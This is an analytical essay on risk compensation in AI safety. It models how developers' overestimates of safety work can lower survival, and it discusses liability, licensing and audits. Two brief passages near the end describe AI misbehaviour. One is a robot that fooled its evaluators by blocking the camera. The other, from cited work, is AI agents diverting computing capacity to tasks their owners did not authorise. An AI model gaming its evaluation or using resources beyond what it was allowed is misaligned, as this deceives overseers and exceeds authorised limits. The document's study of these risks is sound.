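| 8 | 32% | 5% |

The first units of safety work help, even though the developer already overrates each new unit by half when S is 1. Because the developer wants the system so badly, it chooses capabilities that are large compared with its safety work at that stage, so an increase in S improves safety by a larger proportion than it raises capabilities. As S grows, this advantage disappears and the developer's exaggerated response outweighs the safety gain.

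In the model, k determines how much a developer can overrate new safety work before the work becomes harmful. If the developer is again right about its present level of safety and misjudges only the next unit, then with k = −1 and S = 4 it can overrate the work by up to a quarter before the work does harm. With k = 1, the work is harmful even if the developer judges it exactly right. A commenter on Trammell's post suggested, and Trammell agreed, that a safety project has done harm if people think it reduced risk by much more than it did. That rule is reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't match the boundary in the model.

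### Trammell's sign condition

Trammell asks which mistaken beliefs never change whether safety work raises or lowers survival. He claims that, when true survival is exp(−C/S), a misperception never changes the sign of the effect if and only if the perceived survival function has the scaling property with the same factor as the true one, S′/S. This means the developer must believe that doubling safety work lets it double its capabilities at the same chance of survival, though it may be wrong about what that chance is.

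A footnote adds that S must be high enough for the developer to choose a positive C under both the true and the perceived curve. Without this condition, the claim fails even for a twofold overestimate. Suppose k = 1 and S rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A developer with correct beliefs stays at C = 0, so its survival is certain throughout. A developer that doubles every figure thinks S has risen from 1.2 to 1.8, so it raises C from 0.2 to 0.8 and its survival falls from 72 to 41 per cent. The claim also fails for underestimates. As S rises from 1 to 2, an accurate developer starts to take risks and its survival falls from 100 to 61 per cent, while a developer that halves every figure still deploys nothing risky.

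The "if" half follows from the earlier argument about the ratio x = C/S. If the perceived curve scales with the factor S′/S, perceived survival depends only on x. Call it g(x). Since C = Sx, the developer maximises

g(x) × (Sx + k) = S × g(x) × (x + k/S)

As with correct beliefs, safety work influences the choice of x only through k/S.

If k is 0, the best x does not depend on S. If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so a small increase in x raises the payoff from survival by a larger proportion, 1/(x + k/S) per unit of x. The proportional loss in perceived survival stays the same, so the developer chooses a higher x. If k is negative, the proportional gain shrinks as S grows, and the developer chooses a lower x.

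Actual survival is exp(−x), which falls as x rises, so for every k the effect of safety work has the same sign as under correct beliefs.

The proof assumes little about the shape of g, so the developer's belief can be badly wrong without reversing the effect of safety work. Suppose the developer thinks survival is S²/(C + S)², a curve with a quite different shape from the true one. It then chooses C = S − 2k. With k = 1, raising S from 4 to 8 raises C from 2 to 6, and actual survival falls from 61 to 47 per cent. The developer is wrong about survival at almost every level of capabilities, but more safety work still lowers survival, as it would if the developer were right.

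Like the earlier argument, the proof assumes that a best x exists. This assumption fails if capabilities have no ceiling and the developer always thinks the probability of catastrophe is half its true value. The developer then never believes the risk exceeds 50 per cent, however capable the system, so it would keep raising C for ever. A developer that makes the similar mistake of always thinking there is twice as much safety work as there really is would choose a finite C, because the probability of survival it perceives still falls towards zero as C grows.

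As long as a best x exists, the condition covers any bias that depends only on the size of the actual risk. If the developer converts each true probability of survival into a perceived one by a fixed rule, perceived survival still depends only on C/S, so the sign cannot change. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz use this general kind of bias in a different model. Their agent chooses a probability of harm, and a safer environment gives it a better chance of some benefit at each level of harm. The agent underestimates its risk, most severely at moderate levels.

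Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz offer their model as an explanation of why safety measures sometimes increase accidents. In their numerical example, improving the environment by under 3 per cent, from 0.688 to 0.706 on their scale, raises the risk the agent intends to take from 11.8 to 12.5 per cent and the risk it actually takes from about 14 to about 25 per cent. But an unbiased agent would also have taken more risk after the improvement. They assume that higher actual risk always means higher perceived risk, so whenever the intended risk rises, the actual risk rises with it. In this example, the agent's preferences and the options open to it determine whether the risk rises or falls, and the bias accounts for most of the increase.

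### Is the condition really necessary?

The "only if" half of Trammell's claim is less secure. It requires "never" to cover every value of k, because for a particular k, a belief that scales differently from the truth can leave the sign unchanged. For example, when k is 1 and perceived safety is S^1.5, survival falls whether or not people hold that belief.

The "only if" half is correct if the perceived curve is known to have the scaling property with some factor, and the case k = 0 is enough to prove it. Any such curve can be written as a function of C/s(S), where s(S) is some measure of perceived safety. With k = 0, the developer keeps C/s(S) fixed, so C is proportional to s(S). Correct beliefs would leave actual survival constant in this case. For the mistaken belief to do the same, C/S must be constant, so s(S) must be proportional to S. The perceived factor is then S′/S, as the claim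 requires.

Without that restriction, the "only if" half appears to be false. Here is a belief that lacks the scaling property and still never changes the sign. The developer judges survival correctly for every system up to C = S + 1. Beyond that point it thinks each extra unit of capabilities is twice as dangerous as it is, so that perceived survival is

exp(−(2C − S − 1)/S) when C > S + 1

This curve meets the true one at C = S + 1 and then falls more steeply. It cannot have the scaling property, because the bend is at C = 2S when S is 1 but at C = 1.25S when S is 4.

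A developer with k of −1 or more never wants to go past S + 1, so its mistake concerns systems that it would not deploy anyway. It behaves exactly like a developer with correct beliefs. If k is below −1 the mistake does affect its choice. With k = −3 and S = 4, for instance, it stops at C = 5 where an accurate developer would go on to 7. But survival still rises with safety work, from 14 per cent at S = 2 to 29 per cent at S = 4 and 32 per cent at S = 8, and the same direction holds for every k below −1. (The developer's best C/S is either 1/2 − k/S or 1 + 1/S, and both fall as S grows.)

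The problem is more in the wording than in the model. The passage after the claim in *Notes on risk compensation* deals only with perceived curves that have the scaling property, and Trammell may have meant the restriction to apply throughout. The wording still matters to anyone using the condition in practice, because a developer's strange views about the most extreme systems are not enough to show that safety work will have an unexpected effect. The mistake has to concern the systems the developer is choosing among.

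### The belief has to fit the true curve

The condition compares two curves, so a belief that is harmless under one true survival function can reverse the effect of safety work under another. A developer with k = 0 that believes survival is exp(−C/S) chooses C = S. If the belief is true, survival is 37 per cent at every level of safety work.

Now suppose the true chance of survival is 1 − C²/S, so that doubling capabilities without changing that chance takes four times the safety work. The developer still chooses C = S, so the actual chance of survival is 1 − S, which falls from 75 to 50 per cent as S rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With correct beliefs, it would have been two thirds at both values of S.

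Oddly, the developer in this example is too pessimistic about the level of risk both times. It thinks it has a 37 per cent chance of survival, when the true chance is 75 per cent the first time and 50 per cent the second. Safety work still backfires, because the developer is too optimistic about what additional safety work permits. It thinks that doubling S allows it to double C, when the true curve allows an increase of only 41 per cent.

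Swapping the two curves reverses the result. Suppose the developer believes survival is 1 − C²/S when it is actually exp(−C/S). With k = 0, it chooses C = √(S/3), so doubling safety work raises C by 41 per cent, although C could double without lowering actual survival. As S goes from 4 to 8, actual survival therefore rises from 75 to 82 per cent.

The results for proportional and constant errors also depend on the true curve. In one earlier case, each unit of safety work makes one more unit of capabilities completely harmless. With k = 0 and correct beliefs, the developer in that case chose C = 1 until S reached 1, and C = S after that. Its survival therefore rose to 100 per cent and stayed there.

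Suppose this developer overrates its safety work twofold and so thinks that everything up to C = 2S is harmless. Up to S = 0.5 it still chooses C = 1, and its survival rises to 61 per cent, just as it would with correct beliefs. Above S = 0.5 it chooses C = 2S, so each new unit of safety work makes one more unit of capabilities harmless but leads the developer to add two. Survival falls to 37 per cent at S = 1 and 14 per cent at S = 2. A twofold overestimate therefore makes further safety work harmful above S = 0.5, which it could not do under exp(−C/S).

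A constant overestimate of 3 also has a different effect under this curve. The developer chooses C = S + 3, which is always 3 units past the harmless zone, so its chance of survival stays at 5 per cent however much safety work anyone does. Once S is above 1, safety work has no effect on survival with this belief or with the correct one. Under exp(−C/S), further safety work did help when the developer made the same constant error.

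## How large is the distortion, and what if capabilities have a ceiling?

A mistaken belief can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* gives a criterion based on the scaling factor, the multiple by which new safety work lets the developer raise capabilities at the same chance of survival. The mistake magnifies risk compensation if the developer perceives a larger factor than the true one, and lessens it if the developer perceives a smaller one.

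His example is a developer that believes survival is exp(−C/S^z) when it is really exp(−C/S). When S doubles, the true factor is 2 and the perceived factor is 2^z, which is more than 2 if z is above 1 and less than 2 if z is below 1. The table shows five such developers, all with k = 1, as S rises from 4 to 8.

| z | Perceived factor | Capabilities chosen | Actual survival | Proportional change in survival |
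|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 1.3 → 2.5 | 72% → 73% | +1% |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 2.0 → 4.3 | 60% → 59% | −3% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 → 7 | 47% → 42% | −12% |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 4.3 → 11.1 | 34% → 25% | −27% |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 6.0 → 17.4 | 23% → 11% | −49% |

A modest error has a large effect. With z at 1.2, the developer treats a doubling of safety work as a 2.3-fold increase, and the proportional loss of survival more than doubles. With z at 1.4, survival halves. Errors in the other direction lessen the backfire but do not remove it until z falls to about 0.69.

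Nobody knows which row applies to AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so a developer can't check its perceived factor against the true one. The paper also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for the view that better models now help safety researchers get much more done. If he is right, a developer that credits new research at the old rate underrates it, but if he is wrong, a developer that shares his view has a perceived factor that is too high.

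### What counts as a larger response

The criterion does not specify how to measure the size of the response, and the obvious measures give different results. The next table compares three developers with k = 1 as S rises from 4 to 8. One thinks it has half as much safety work as it really does, one estimates the amount correctly, and one thinks it has twice as much.

| Measure | Underrates safety by half | Judges correctly | Overrates safety twofold |
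|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities chosen | 1 → 3 | 3 → 7 | 7 → 15 |
| Rise in capabilities | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Proportional rise in capabilities | 200% | 133% | 114% |
| Evans's *f* | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Actual survival | 78% → 69% | 47% → 42% | 17% → 15% |
| Fall in percentage points | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Proportional fall in survival | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The overconfident developer compensates twice as much as the accurate one when measured by added capabilities, but less when measured by percentage points of survival or by Evans's *f*. The proportional fall in survival, which Trammell's criterion tracks, is the same for all three developers. All three perceive a factor of 2, which is the true factor, so the criterion implies that their mistakes do not change the size of the effect.

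The reason lies in the ratio C/S, since the proportional change in survival depends only on how much that ratio rises. A developer with perceived safety s(S) chooses C = s(S) − k, so

C/S = s(S)/S − k/S

The last term is the same whatever the developer believes. A mistaken belief therefore makes C/S rise by more than it otherwise would exactly when s(S)/S rises, that is, when perceived safety grows by a larger factor than actual safety. For the developer that overrates safety twofold, s(S)/S is 2 both before and after the new work.

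The overconfident developer responds more strongly, but it also has more to gain from the new safety work. If it had stayed at C = 7, that work would have multiplied its chance of survival by 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the accurate developer if it had stayed at C = 3. The larger response cancels the larger gain, and both developers end up with a chance of survival 12 per cent lower than when they started.

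The match is exact only if the developer is right about the shape of the survival curve and wrong only about S. Trammell states the criterion for any perceived curve with the scaling property, which is too broad. A developer that believes survival is S²/(C + S)² also has a perceived factor of 2, but with k = 1 its actual survival falls by 22 per cent when S goes from 4 to 8, nearly twice the accurate developer's loss. If k is 0, the criterion holds for every perceived curve with the scaling property, because the developer multiplies its capabilities by exactly the perceived factor. The criterion is still a good guide when k is small compared with S.

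Percentage points are the right measure for people who only want to prevent the catastrophe, because they give the change in its probability. By that measure, the new safety work does less harm when the developer is overconfident, but only because that developer had already given up most of its chance of survival. The proportional measure is more useful if the world must also survive other, independent dangers. The overall chance of survival is then the product of the separate chances, so a 12 per cent fall in one lowers the overall chance by 12 per cent.

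None of these measures of change shows how much the mistake lowers the chance of survival itself. In the basic model, a developer that overrates safety twofold has 37 per cent of the accurate developer's chance of survival at every S at which both deploy something, and one that overrates it threefold has 14 per cent. Researchers who compared survival before and after the new work would find the same 12 per cent fall for the overconfident developer as for the accurate one. They could easily conclude that overconfidence was harmless, although at S = 4 it lowers the chance of survival by 30 percentage points. More safety work does not make up for this loss as long as the developer can always add capabilities.

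### A ceiling on capabilities

More capable systems cost more to build and run, so even a developer with no safety worries would stop adding capabilities at some point. Trammell's simplest way to model this is a fixed ceiling on C. The developer chooses C = S − k until C reaches the ceiling, and then C stays there. After that, further safety work has its full effect, because the developer can no longer offset it by adding capabilities.

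Suppose the ceiling is 10 and k is 1.

| Safety work (S) | Accurate developer: C | Survival | Developer that overrates safety twofold: C | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 7 | 17% |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 44% | 10 | 16% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 10 | 29% |
| 11 | 10 | 40% | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |

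As safety work S increases, the accurate developer's chance of survival falls from 100 per cent to 40 per cent at S = 11, then recovers slowly, reaching 90 per cent again at about S = 95. Trammell expects this kind of U-shaped curve to be typical when k is positive and capabilities have a ceiling.

The overconfident developer reaches the ceiling at S = 5.5, where its survival is 16 per cent. As S goes from 5.5 to 11, safety work lowers the accurate developer's survival from 44 to 40 per cent and raises the overconfident developer's from 16 to 40 per cent. In the basic model, a twofold overestimate could not change the direction of the effect once both developers had begun to deploy, but with a ceiling it can. Trammell's sign condition therefore also requires that the ceiling not bind under either the true or the perceived curve. He discusses mistaken beliefs before he introduces the ceiling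 and does not analyse them together.

The overconfident developer is less safe than the accurate one throughout that range, so this is not a point in favour of overconfidence. Safety work helps the overconfident developer because it is already taking as much risk as it ever will.

The overconfident developer believes that its chance of survival is exp(−C/2S), and the true chance, exp(−C/S), is the square of that at every S. At S = 5.5 it behaves like an accurate developer with S = 11, so it believes that its chance is 40 per cent when it is really 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 per cent. A twofold overestimate therefore halves the amount of safety work at which survival starts to rise, and squares the chance of survival at that point. For a cautious developer that underrates safety by half, survival starts to rise at S = 22, where it is 63 per cent. Between S = 11 and S = 22, more safety work lowers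 the cautious developer's chance of survival while raising the accurate developer's.

If the developer instead overrates safety by a constant 3 units, the U-shaped survival curve loses its falling left side, because this developer deploys something dangerous even with almost no safety work. Its chance of survival rises throughout as safety work increases, from 5 per cent at S = 1 to 22 per cent at S = 4 and 29 per cent at S = 8, where it reaches the capability ceiling.

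A fixed ceiling makes the developer stop very abruptly, and Trammell finds this implausible. Making aeroplanes 1 per cent safer would not make pilots 1 per cent more careless, he says, but it would presumably make them a little more careless. In a more realistic version, each step in capabilities adds less benefit than the one before, until the last steps add almost nothing. Let c be capabilities on some ordinary scale, and suppose that they are worth 2c − c²/10 to the developer, which peaks at 10 when c is 10. If survival is exp(−c/S) and k is 1, the best choice is

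c = 10 + S − √(S² + 110)

once S is above 0.5. Survival then falls to about 50 per cent at S = 3.3 and rises after that, to 58 per cent at S = 10 and 91 per cent at S = 100. The developer never quite reaches the ceiling, and it still raises c from 8.9 to 9.5 as S goes from 50 to 100.

In this version, the turning point comes when the developer is getting only 41 per cent of the benefit it could get if safety were no concern, so safety work can start to help well before a developer has gained all it can. The squaring shortcut still applies, so a developer that overrates safety twofold reaches its turning point at about S = 1.7, where survival is 25 per cent.

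A legal limit on capabilities acts like a lower ceiling, and Trammell suggests policies that raise S and cap C together. Suppose a law in the fixed-ceiling example forbids C above 5. At S = 5.5 the accurate developer wants only 4.5, so the law does not affect it. The overconfident developer must cut C from 10 to 5, which raises its chance of survival from 16 to 40 per cent even though its belief is as wrong as before.

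### Aircraft, heroin and racing cars

Commercial aviation seems to be well up the right arm of the U. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (Flight Safety Foundation, *Steady Improvement*). That is a 39-fold improvement, and Fortune (2025) reports that the annual rate of improvement did not slow over the decades.

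Passengers could not have offset the fall in risk by flying more. Someone who took ten flights a year in the early 1970s would now have to take about 390, more than one a day, to run the same yearly risk. Hardly anybody wants to fly that much, however safe it is. Airlines also have little to gain from carelessness, which Trammell supposes would make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers the few minutes of the safety video. But the figures start in 1968, when flying was already common, so they provide no evidence for the left arm of the U. That part rests on the idea that almost nobody would board an aircraft as dangerous as the earliest ones.

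Trammell places heroin on the left arm. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but fewer people use it, which he attributes mainly to the danger. (Heroin is also illegal and socially discouraged, but largely for the same reason.) If so, users as a whole get only a small fraction of the enjoyment they would get from a harmless version. Heroin currently causes fewer deaths than alcohol. Trammell thinks that if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and more would die of it than now die of drink. The conclusion of this thought experiment depends on his guess about how popular the safer drug would be. It also assumes that the improvement stops at the safety of alcohol, since a completely harmless heroin would kill nobody.

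Motor racing is the example with the most data. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, so safety fears may hold drivers well below the speed they would otherwise choose. Trammell thinks this is a large part of why compensation seems stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, than on ordinary roads. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR. Racing data are also cleaner than road traffic data because the same drivers can be followed on the same tracks in the same weather, as Sobel says in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

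The word "backfires" in that headline is accurate only if accidents are the measure. Jayski's *Study* (2007), a notice on a NASCAR news site, reports that accidents rose but total injuries fell, because the riskier driving offset only part of the safety gain. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) also found more accidents on the track after a major safety rule, along with more risk to spectators and pit crews. A stronger car doesn't protect people outside it, so the rule may well have left them worse off.

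Formula One drivers seem to have compensated more fully. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963–1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. This seems to conflict with Evans's view that people react much more to the chance of a crash than to how badly it would hurt them, though he was writing about ordinary motorists.

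The racing evidence therefore supports Trammell's ranking of the three activities better than it supports the basic model. If k is positive and no ceiling is near, safer cars should have led to more driver casualties, but in these studies casualties fell or stayed level. Racing drivers may be closer to their ceiling than he assumes, or the new equipment may have helped most at speeds they were already driving, in which case the scaling property fails.

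*AI Safety* (2024) argues that a safety measure may only postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful, which would make the failure worse. It compares the system to a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk improves her grip, so she gets higher before she falls and ends up worse off than she would have been without it. The climber need not become any bolder, so this is not risk compensation in the usual sense. The argument requires that failure is certain. It also requires that capabilities have no ceiling, since chalk could not make the fall much worse on a four-foot boulder.

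### The threshold for abstaining

At the lower edge, a developer with correct beliefs deploys nothing dangerous until S exceeds k. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes much the same point as Trammell about unreliable aeroplanes, and adds that people are more likely to hold back after the first accidents and when the stakes are higher.

But a developer decides whether to abstain based on the safety it perceives. If it overestimates safety by a factor of two, it starts to deploy when 2S exceeds k, which is half the correct threshold. With k = 1, it deploys when S is between 0.5 and 1, where an accurate developer would still abstain, and its survival falls to 37 per cent by S = 1.

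The twofold error does the most damage at S = 1, where the accurate developer is just about to start deploying. There it reduces the chance of survival by 63 percentage points. In the example with a ceiling of 10, the loss shrinks to 30 points at S = 4 and 13 at S = 8. It is zero from S = 11, because both developers then deploy everything they want. The same degree of overconfidence may therefore matter far more for one developer than for another.

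These figures assume that a developer can begin with a very small C, but often the choice is whether to release one finished system. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in this situation. If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer keeps it back, and if it is very safe, releasing it does little harm. In the valley between, release is good for the developer but bad for society, because the developer takes much of the gain while society bears much of the risk. A project that makes a very unsafe system only safe enough for the developer to release therefore leaves society worse off.

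Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose the system has C = 3 and the developer's k is 1. A release that goes well is worth 4 and abstaining is worth 1, so the developer releases once it thinks the chance of survival is above 25 per cent. If it judges correctly, that happens at S = 2.2. Suppose society has more to lose, and values abstaining at 9 and a successful release at 12. It wants a survival chance of at least 75 per cent, which takes an S of 10.4, so the valley runs from 2.2 to 10.4.

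Guest and his co-authors assume a developer with a reasonably accurate sense of the risk, but add that one might also enter the valley unwittingly. Safety work can itself cause this if it makes a system look safer than it is. They mention a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, convincing its evaluators that it had succeeded. In the numerical example, a developer that overrates safety twofold releases the system at S = 1.1, still believing that the chance of survival is 25 per cent. The actual chance is the square of that, about 6 per cent.

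## When does a safety improvement leave the decision-maker worse off by its own standards?

People often accept more risk in exchange for something they want, so a rise in risk does not by itself leave them worse off. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, give an example in which nobody is mistaken. A disease takes 10 years of healthy life from each person who catches it. People can lower their risk by taking precautions, but these are a nuisance. At first, their best choice is to take enough precautions to bring the risk down to 20 per cent, and the nuisance is as bad for them as losing 5 healthy years. Then a better treatment cuts the loss from the disease to 9 years, so people take fewer precautions and the risk rises to 30 per cent.

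The expected loss from the disease rises from 2 years to 2.7, but the burden of precautions falls to about 4 years, so the total burden falls from 7 years to 6.75. A health official who assumed unchanged behaviour would have valued the treatment at 0.2 years per person, a 20 per cent chance of saving one year. It is worth 0.25 years because people can relax their precautions.

### The envelope argument

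Safety work cannot leave a developer with correct beliefs worse off by its own values. Suppose outsiders raise S and the developer leaves C unchanged. The system is as useful as before and less likely to cause a catastrophe, so expected utility rises, or stays the same if C is 0. The developer can always leave C unchanged, so if it judges the risk correctly and picks a different C, that choice must be at least as good by its own values.

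With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, survival is 61 per cent and expected utility is 1.21. If S rises to 4 and the developer stays at C = 1, survival is 78 per cent and expected utility is 1.56. But the developer prefers C = 3, where survival is only 47 per cent and expected utility is 1.89. By its own values, two more units of capabilities are worth a 31-percentage-point reduction in survival.

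For small changes in S, economists call this the envelope theorem. Because gain and loss balance at the best C, a small adjustment of C makes almost no difference to expected utility. Only the direct effect of the safety work is left:

rate of gain = exp(−C/S) × (C + k) × C/S²

This is never negative, whatever happens to survival. The argument depends on the developer not paying for the safety work, and on nobody else responding to it in a way that hurts the developer.

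### What a mistaken belief changes

Here, a developer is "worse off by its own standards" if its expected utility falls, calculated with its own values but the actual chance of survival. A mistaken developer may therefore think that it has gained when it has lost. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) calls a regulator paternalistic if he calculates welfare with his own beliefs, and populist if he uses the citizens' beliefs. The citizens of Happyville wrongly believe that their drinking water is contaminated. A populist regulator may pay to clean it, but so may a paternalistic one who knows that it is clean. If frightened citizens buy bottled water, for instance, a clean-up that they trust saves them the expense. A measure that removes no danger can therefore make mistaken people better off. The developer faces the reverse problem, in which a measure that removes real danger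 leaves the developer worse off.

The table compares three developers with k = 1 as S rises from 2 to 4.

| Developer's belief | Capabilities chosen | Actual survival | Expected utility it thinks it has | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 → 3 | 61% → 47% | 1.21 → 1.89 | 1.21 → 1.89 |
| Safety always overrated twofold | 3 → 7 | 22% → 17% | 1.89 → 3.33 | 0.89 → 1.39 |
| Perceived safety S² | 3 → 15 | 22% → 2% | 1.89 → 6.27 | 0.89 → 0.38 |

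The third developer thinks the value of its position has more than tripled, but the value has actually fallen by more than half. It was already past its best C, and the safety work leads it to overshoot by much more. It would have done better to deploy nothing, which is worth k = 1 at every level of S. It starts to deploy when S passes 1, and every further unit of safety work leaves it worse off.

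The example depends on capabilities having no upper limit. If C could not exceed 10, the third developer would choose C = 10, and its actual expected utility at S = 4 would be 0.90, about the same as at S = 2.

The twofold overestimate lowers the developer's expected utility, but that utility still rises as S goes from 2 to 4. Whenever S is above k, it is 74 per cent of the accurate developer's, so the two rise together. Below k, where the developer deploys too early, its expected utility falls from 1 at S = 0.5 to 0.74 at S = 1, and it does not return to 1 until S is about 2.5.

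Both results follow from a general condition. A developer that deploys something chooses C = s(S) − k, so its actual expected utility is exp(−(s(S) − k)/S) × s(S). Differentiating the logarithm of this shows that more safety work makes the developer better off exactly when

r × (s(S) − S) < s(S) − k

where r is the percentage by which perceived safety grows when actual safety grows by 1 per cent. The right-hand side is positive, because the developer is deploying. If it underrates its safety or judges it correctly, the left-hand side is zero or negative (assuming that perceived safety never falls when real safety rises), so a small amount of extra safety work cannot hurt it. An overconfident developer can lose in two ways: S may be below k, or perceived safety may be growing proportionally faster than actual safety.

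Even then a loss is not certain, and the condition for avoiding one is much easier to meet than the earlier condition for survival to rise. For the developer whose perceived safety is S^1.5, raising S from 4 to 8 lowers survival from 17 to 7 per cent but raises actual expected utility from 1.39 to 1.52. A developer that correctly believes S is 4 before it rises to 8 ends up worse off by its own values only if it thinks S has risen to about 20 or more, which means mistaking a doubling for at least a fivefold increase.

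### A yes-or-no decision

A developer that can adjust C a little at a time has some protection against its own errors, because going slightly past the best C leaves it barely worse off. It has no such protection if it must either release a finished system or withhold it.

Suppose that a successful release is worth 10 to the developer, withholding the system is worth 9, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Releasing the system is better than withholding it only if the chance of survival is above 90 per cent. The true chance is 50 per cent, but the developer thinks it is 85 per cent. This serious mistake is so far harmless, because the developer expects a release to be worth only 8.5 and therefore withholds the system, which is worth 9.

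Safety work now raises the true chance of survival to 70 per cent and the perceived chance to 95. A release looks worth 9.5, so the developer goes ahead. It thinks it has gained half a point, but the release is really worth 7, so the developer has lost 2 points.

The safety work raised the true value of a release from 5 to 7, and it raised the true chance of safety by twice as many percentage points as the developer believed. It still did harm because it pushed the perceived chance above the 90 per cent line while the true chance remained below it.

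A constant error can have the same effect. Suppose a developer always thinks the chance of catastrophe is half what it really is. If safety work cuts the true chance from 30 to 15 per cent, the perceived chance falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent, and the developer releases the system for an expected value of 8.5 when not releasing would have given it 9. To predict how safety work will affect such a decision, researchers need to know how close the developer is to releasing as well as how wrong its risk estimate is.

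More safety work eventually removes the loss. Once the true probability of survival reaches 90 per cent, releasing is worth as much as withholding, and beyond that the developer gains by releasing. A developer with correct beliefs would have waited until then, so its expected value would never have dropped below 9.

### When other people bear the harm

Safety work also leads to a bad release in the "dangerous valley" described by Guest and colleagues, but in that case the developer judges the risk correctly and gains, while other people bear the losses.

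Suppose, in the example, that a successful release makes no difference to those people but they lose 30 in a catastrophe. Counting everyone, a release is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is at least 97.5 per cent. For the developer alone, it is worthwhile from 90 per cent, so the valley runs from 90 to 97.5. If safety work raises survival from 85 to 92 per cent, a well-informed developer releases the system, for an expected gain of 0.2 to itself and an expected loss of 2.4 to everyone else.

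When many people compensate at once, a safety improvement can leave all of them worse off. In another of Hoy and Polborn's examples, each person's own precautions supply only 30 per cent of their protection against a disease, and other people's precautions supply the rest. A better treatment again cuts the loss from 10 years to 9. Everyone becomes a little less careful, which raises the risk from 10 to 13 per cent and the total burden from 1.45 to 1.535 years per person. This happens even though the treatment is free and nobody has misjudged anything. The envelope argument fails here because each person chooses only their own response but is also harmed by everyone else's. Hoy and Polborn prove that without such side effects on others, better safety technology always makes people better off.

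Bolder driving can also affect other people financially, through insurance. Gossner and Picard (2005), in *On the Consequences of Behavioral Adaptations in the Cost–Benefit Analysis*, study how to value road safety measures when drivers' behavior has such effects.

Harm to others can also grow because companies sell more of a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers harm to consumers that companies' fines do not cover. Safety investment reduces the harm per unit but increases production. Total harm to consumers falls if the investment can remove most of the harm per unit, but it can rise if much of that harm cannot be removed.

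Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, applies similar reasoning to firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to tasks that the owners did not authorise, and more diversion across the economy makes a loss that hits every firm more likely. The owners foresee how their own agents will behave, but each treats the common risk as given, so together they may install too much capacity. More spending on verification weakens the agents' incentive to divert capacity, but it doesn't necessarily help. When all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the intended reduction in diversion disappears. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification, similar to Trammell's proposal to raise S and cap C together, can raise welfare.

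### Why the two problems need different remedies

A mistaken developer can also harm others, which adds to the loss it causes itself. In the first version of the release example, where the true chance of survival was 70 per cent, the developer lost 2 by its mistake. If other people also lose 30 in a catastrophe, their expected loss is another 9.

Guest and colleagues treat the two problems separately. For the first, which they call the "false sense of security problem", they recommend better information, such as assessments by outside auditors. For the dangerous valley, they recommend licences, which would let a regulator block a release, and a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example had to give away half of the extra point it gains from a successful release, it would wait until the chance of survival was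 about 95 per cent instead of 90.

The next table shows how information and liability each affect the true chance of survival at which the developer releases the system. The right figure for society is 97.5 per cent.

| Developer's belief | Pays nothing for harm to others | Pays in full for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk is half what it is | 80% | 95% |
| Judges the risk correctly | 90% | 97.5% |

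Information alone moves the mistaken developer from 80 to 90 per cent, which protects it from its own mistake but leaves it in the valley. Liability alone moves it to 95 per cent, a larger improvement in this example, but the developer still makes some bad releases because it also halves its estimate of what it will have to pay. It reaches 97.5 per cent only with both remedies.

A court could try to make up for the mistake with a heavier penalty. The mistaken developer would wait for 97.5 per cent if it faced a bill of 70 instead of 30. But the court would have to know how mistaken the developer was. A well-informed developer facing the same bill would also wait for 98.75 per cent and withhold some systems that society would want.

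Liability can work better when the liable party is not the one misjudging the risk. *Controlling Product Risks when Consumers are Heterogeneously Overconfident* (2014) compares producer liability with minimum quality standards for products whose buyers underestimate the risk to different degrees. In that setting, the liable producer may judge the risk better than its customers do. An AI developer that overrates its own safety work is both liable and mistaken, so liability may work less well.

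Liability also works only if the developer can pay. If the developer in the example can afford no more than 5, it will wait only for 93 per cent, even if its beliefs are correct. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can collect damages. Compulsory insurance may not fully fill the gap, because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) predicts that insurers will guarantee only a minimum level of safety, not the efficient one, when market pressures distort the care that firms take.

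If a developer needs a licence to proceed, the regulator makes the decision, so the outcome does not depend on the developer's beliefs or finances. Licensing helps only if the regulator judges the risk better than the developer does, and Guest and colleagues say that superficial safety work could mislead regulators, among others.

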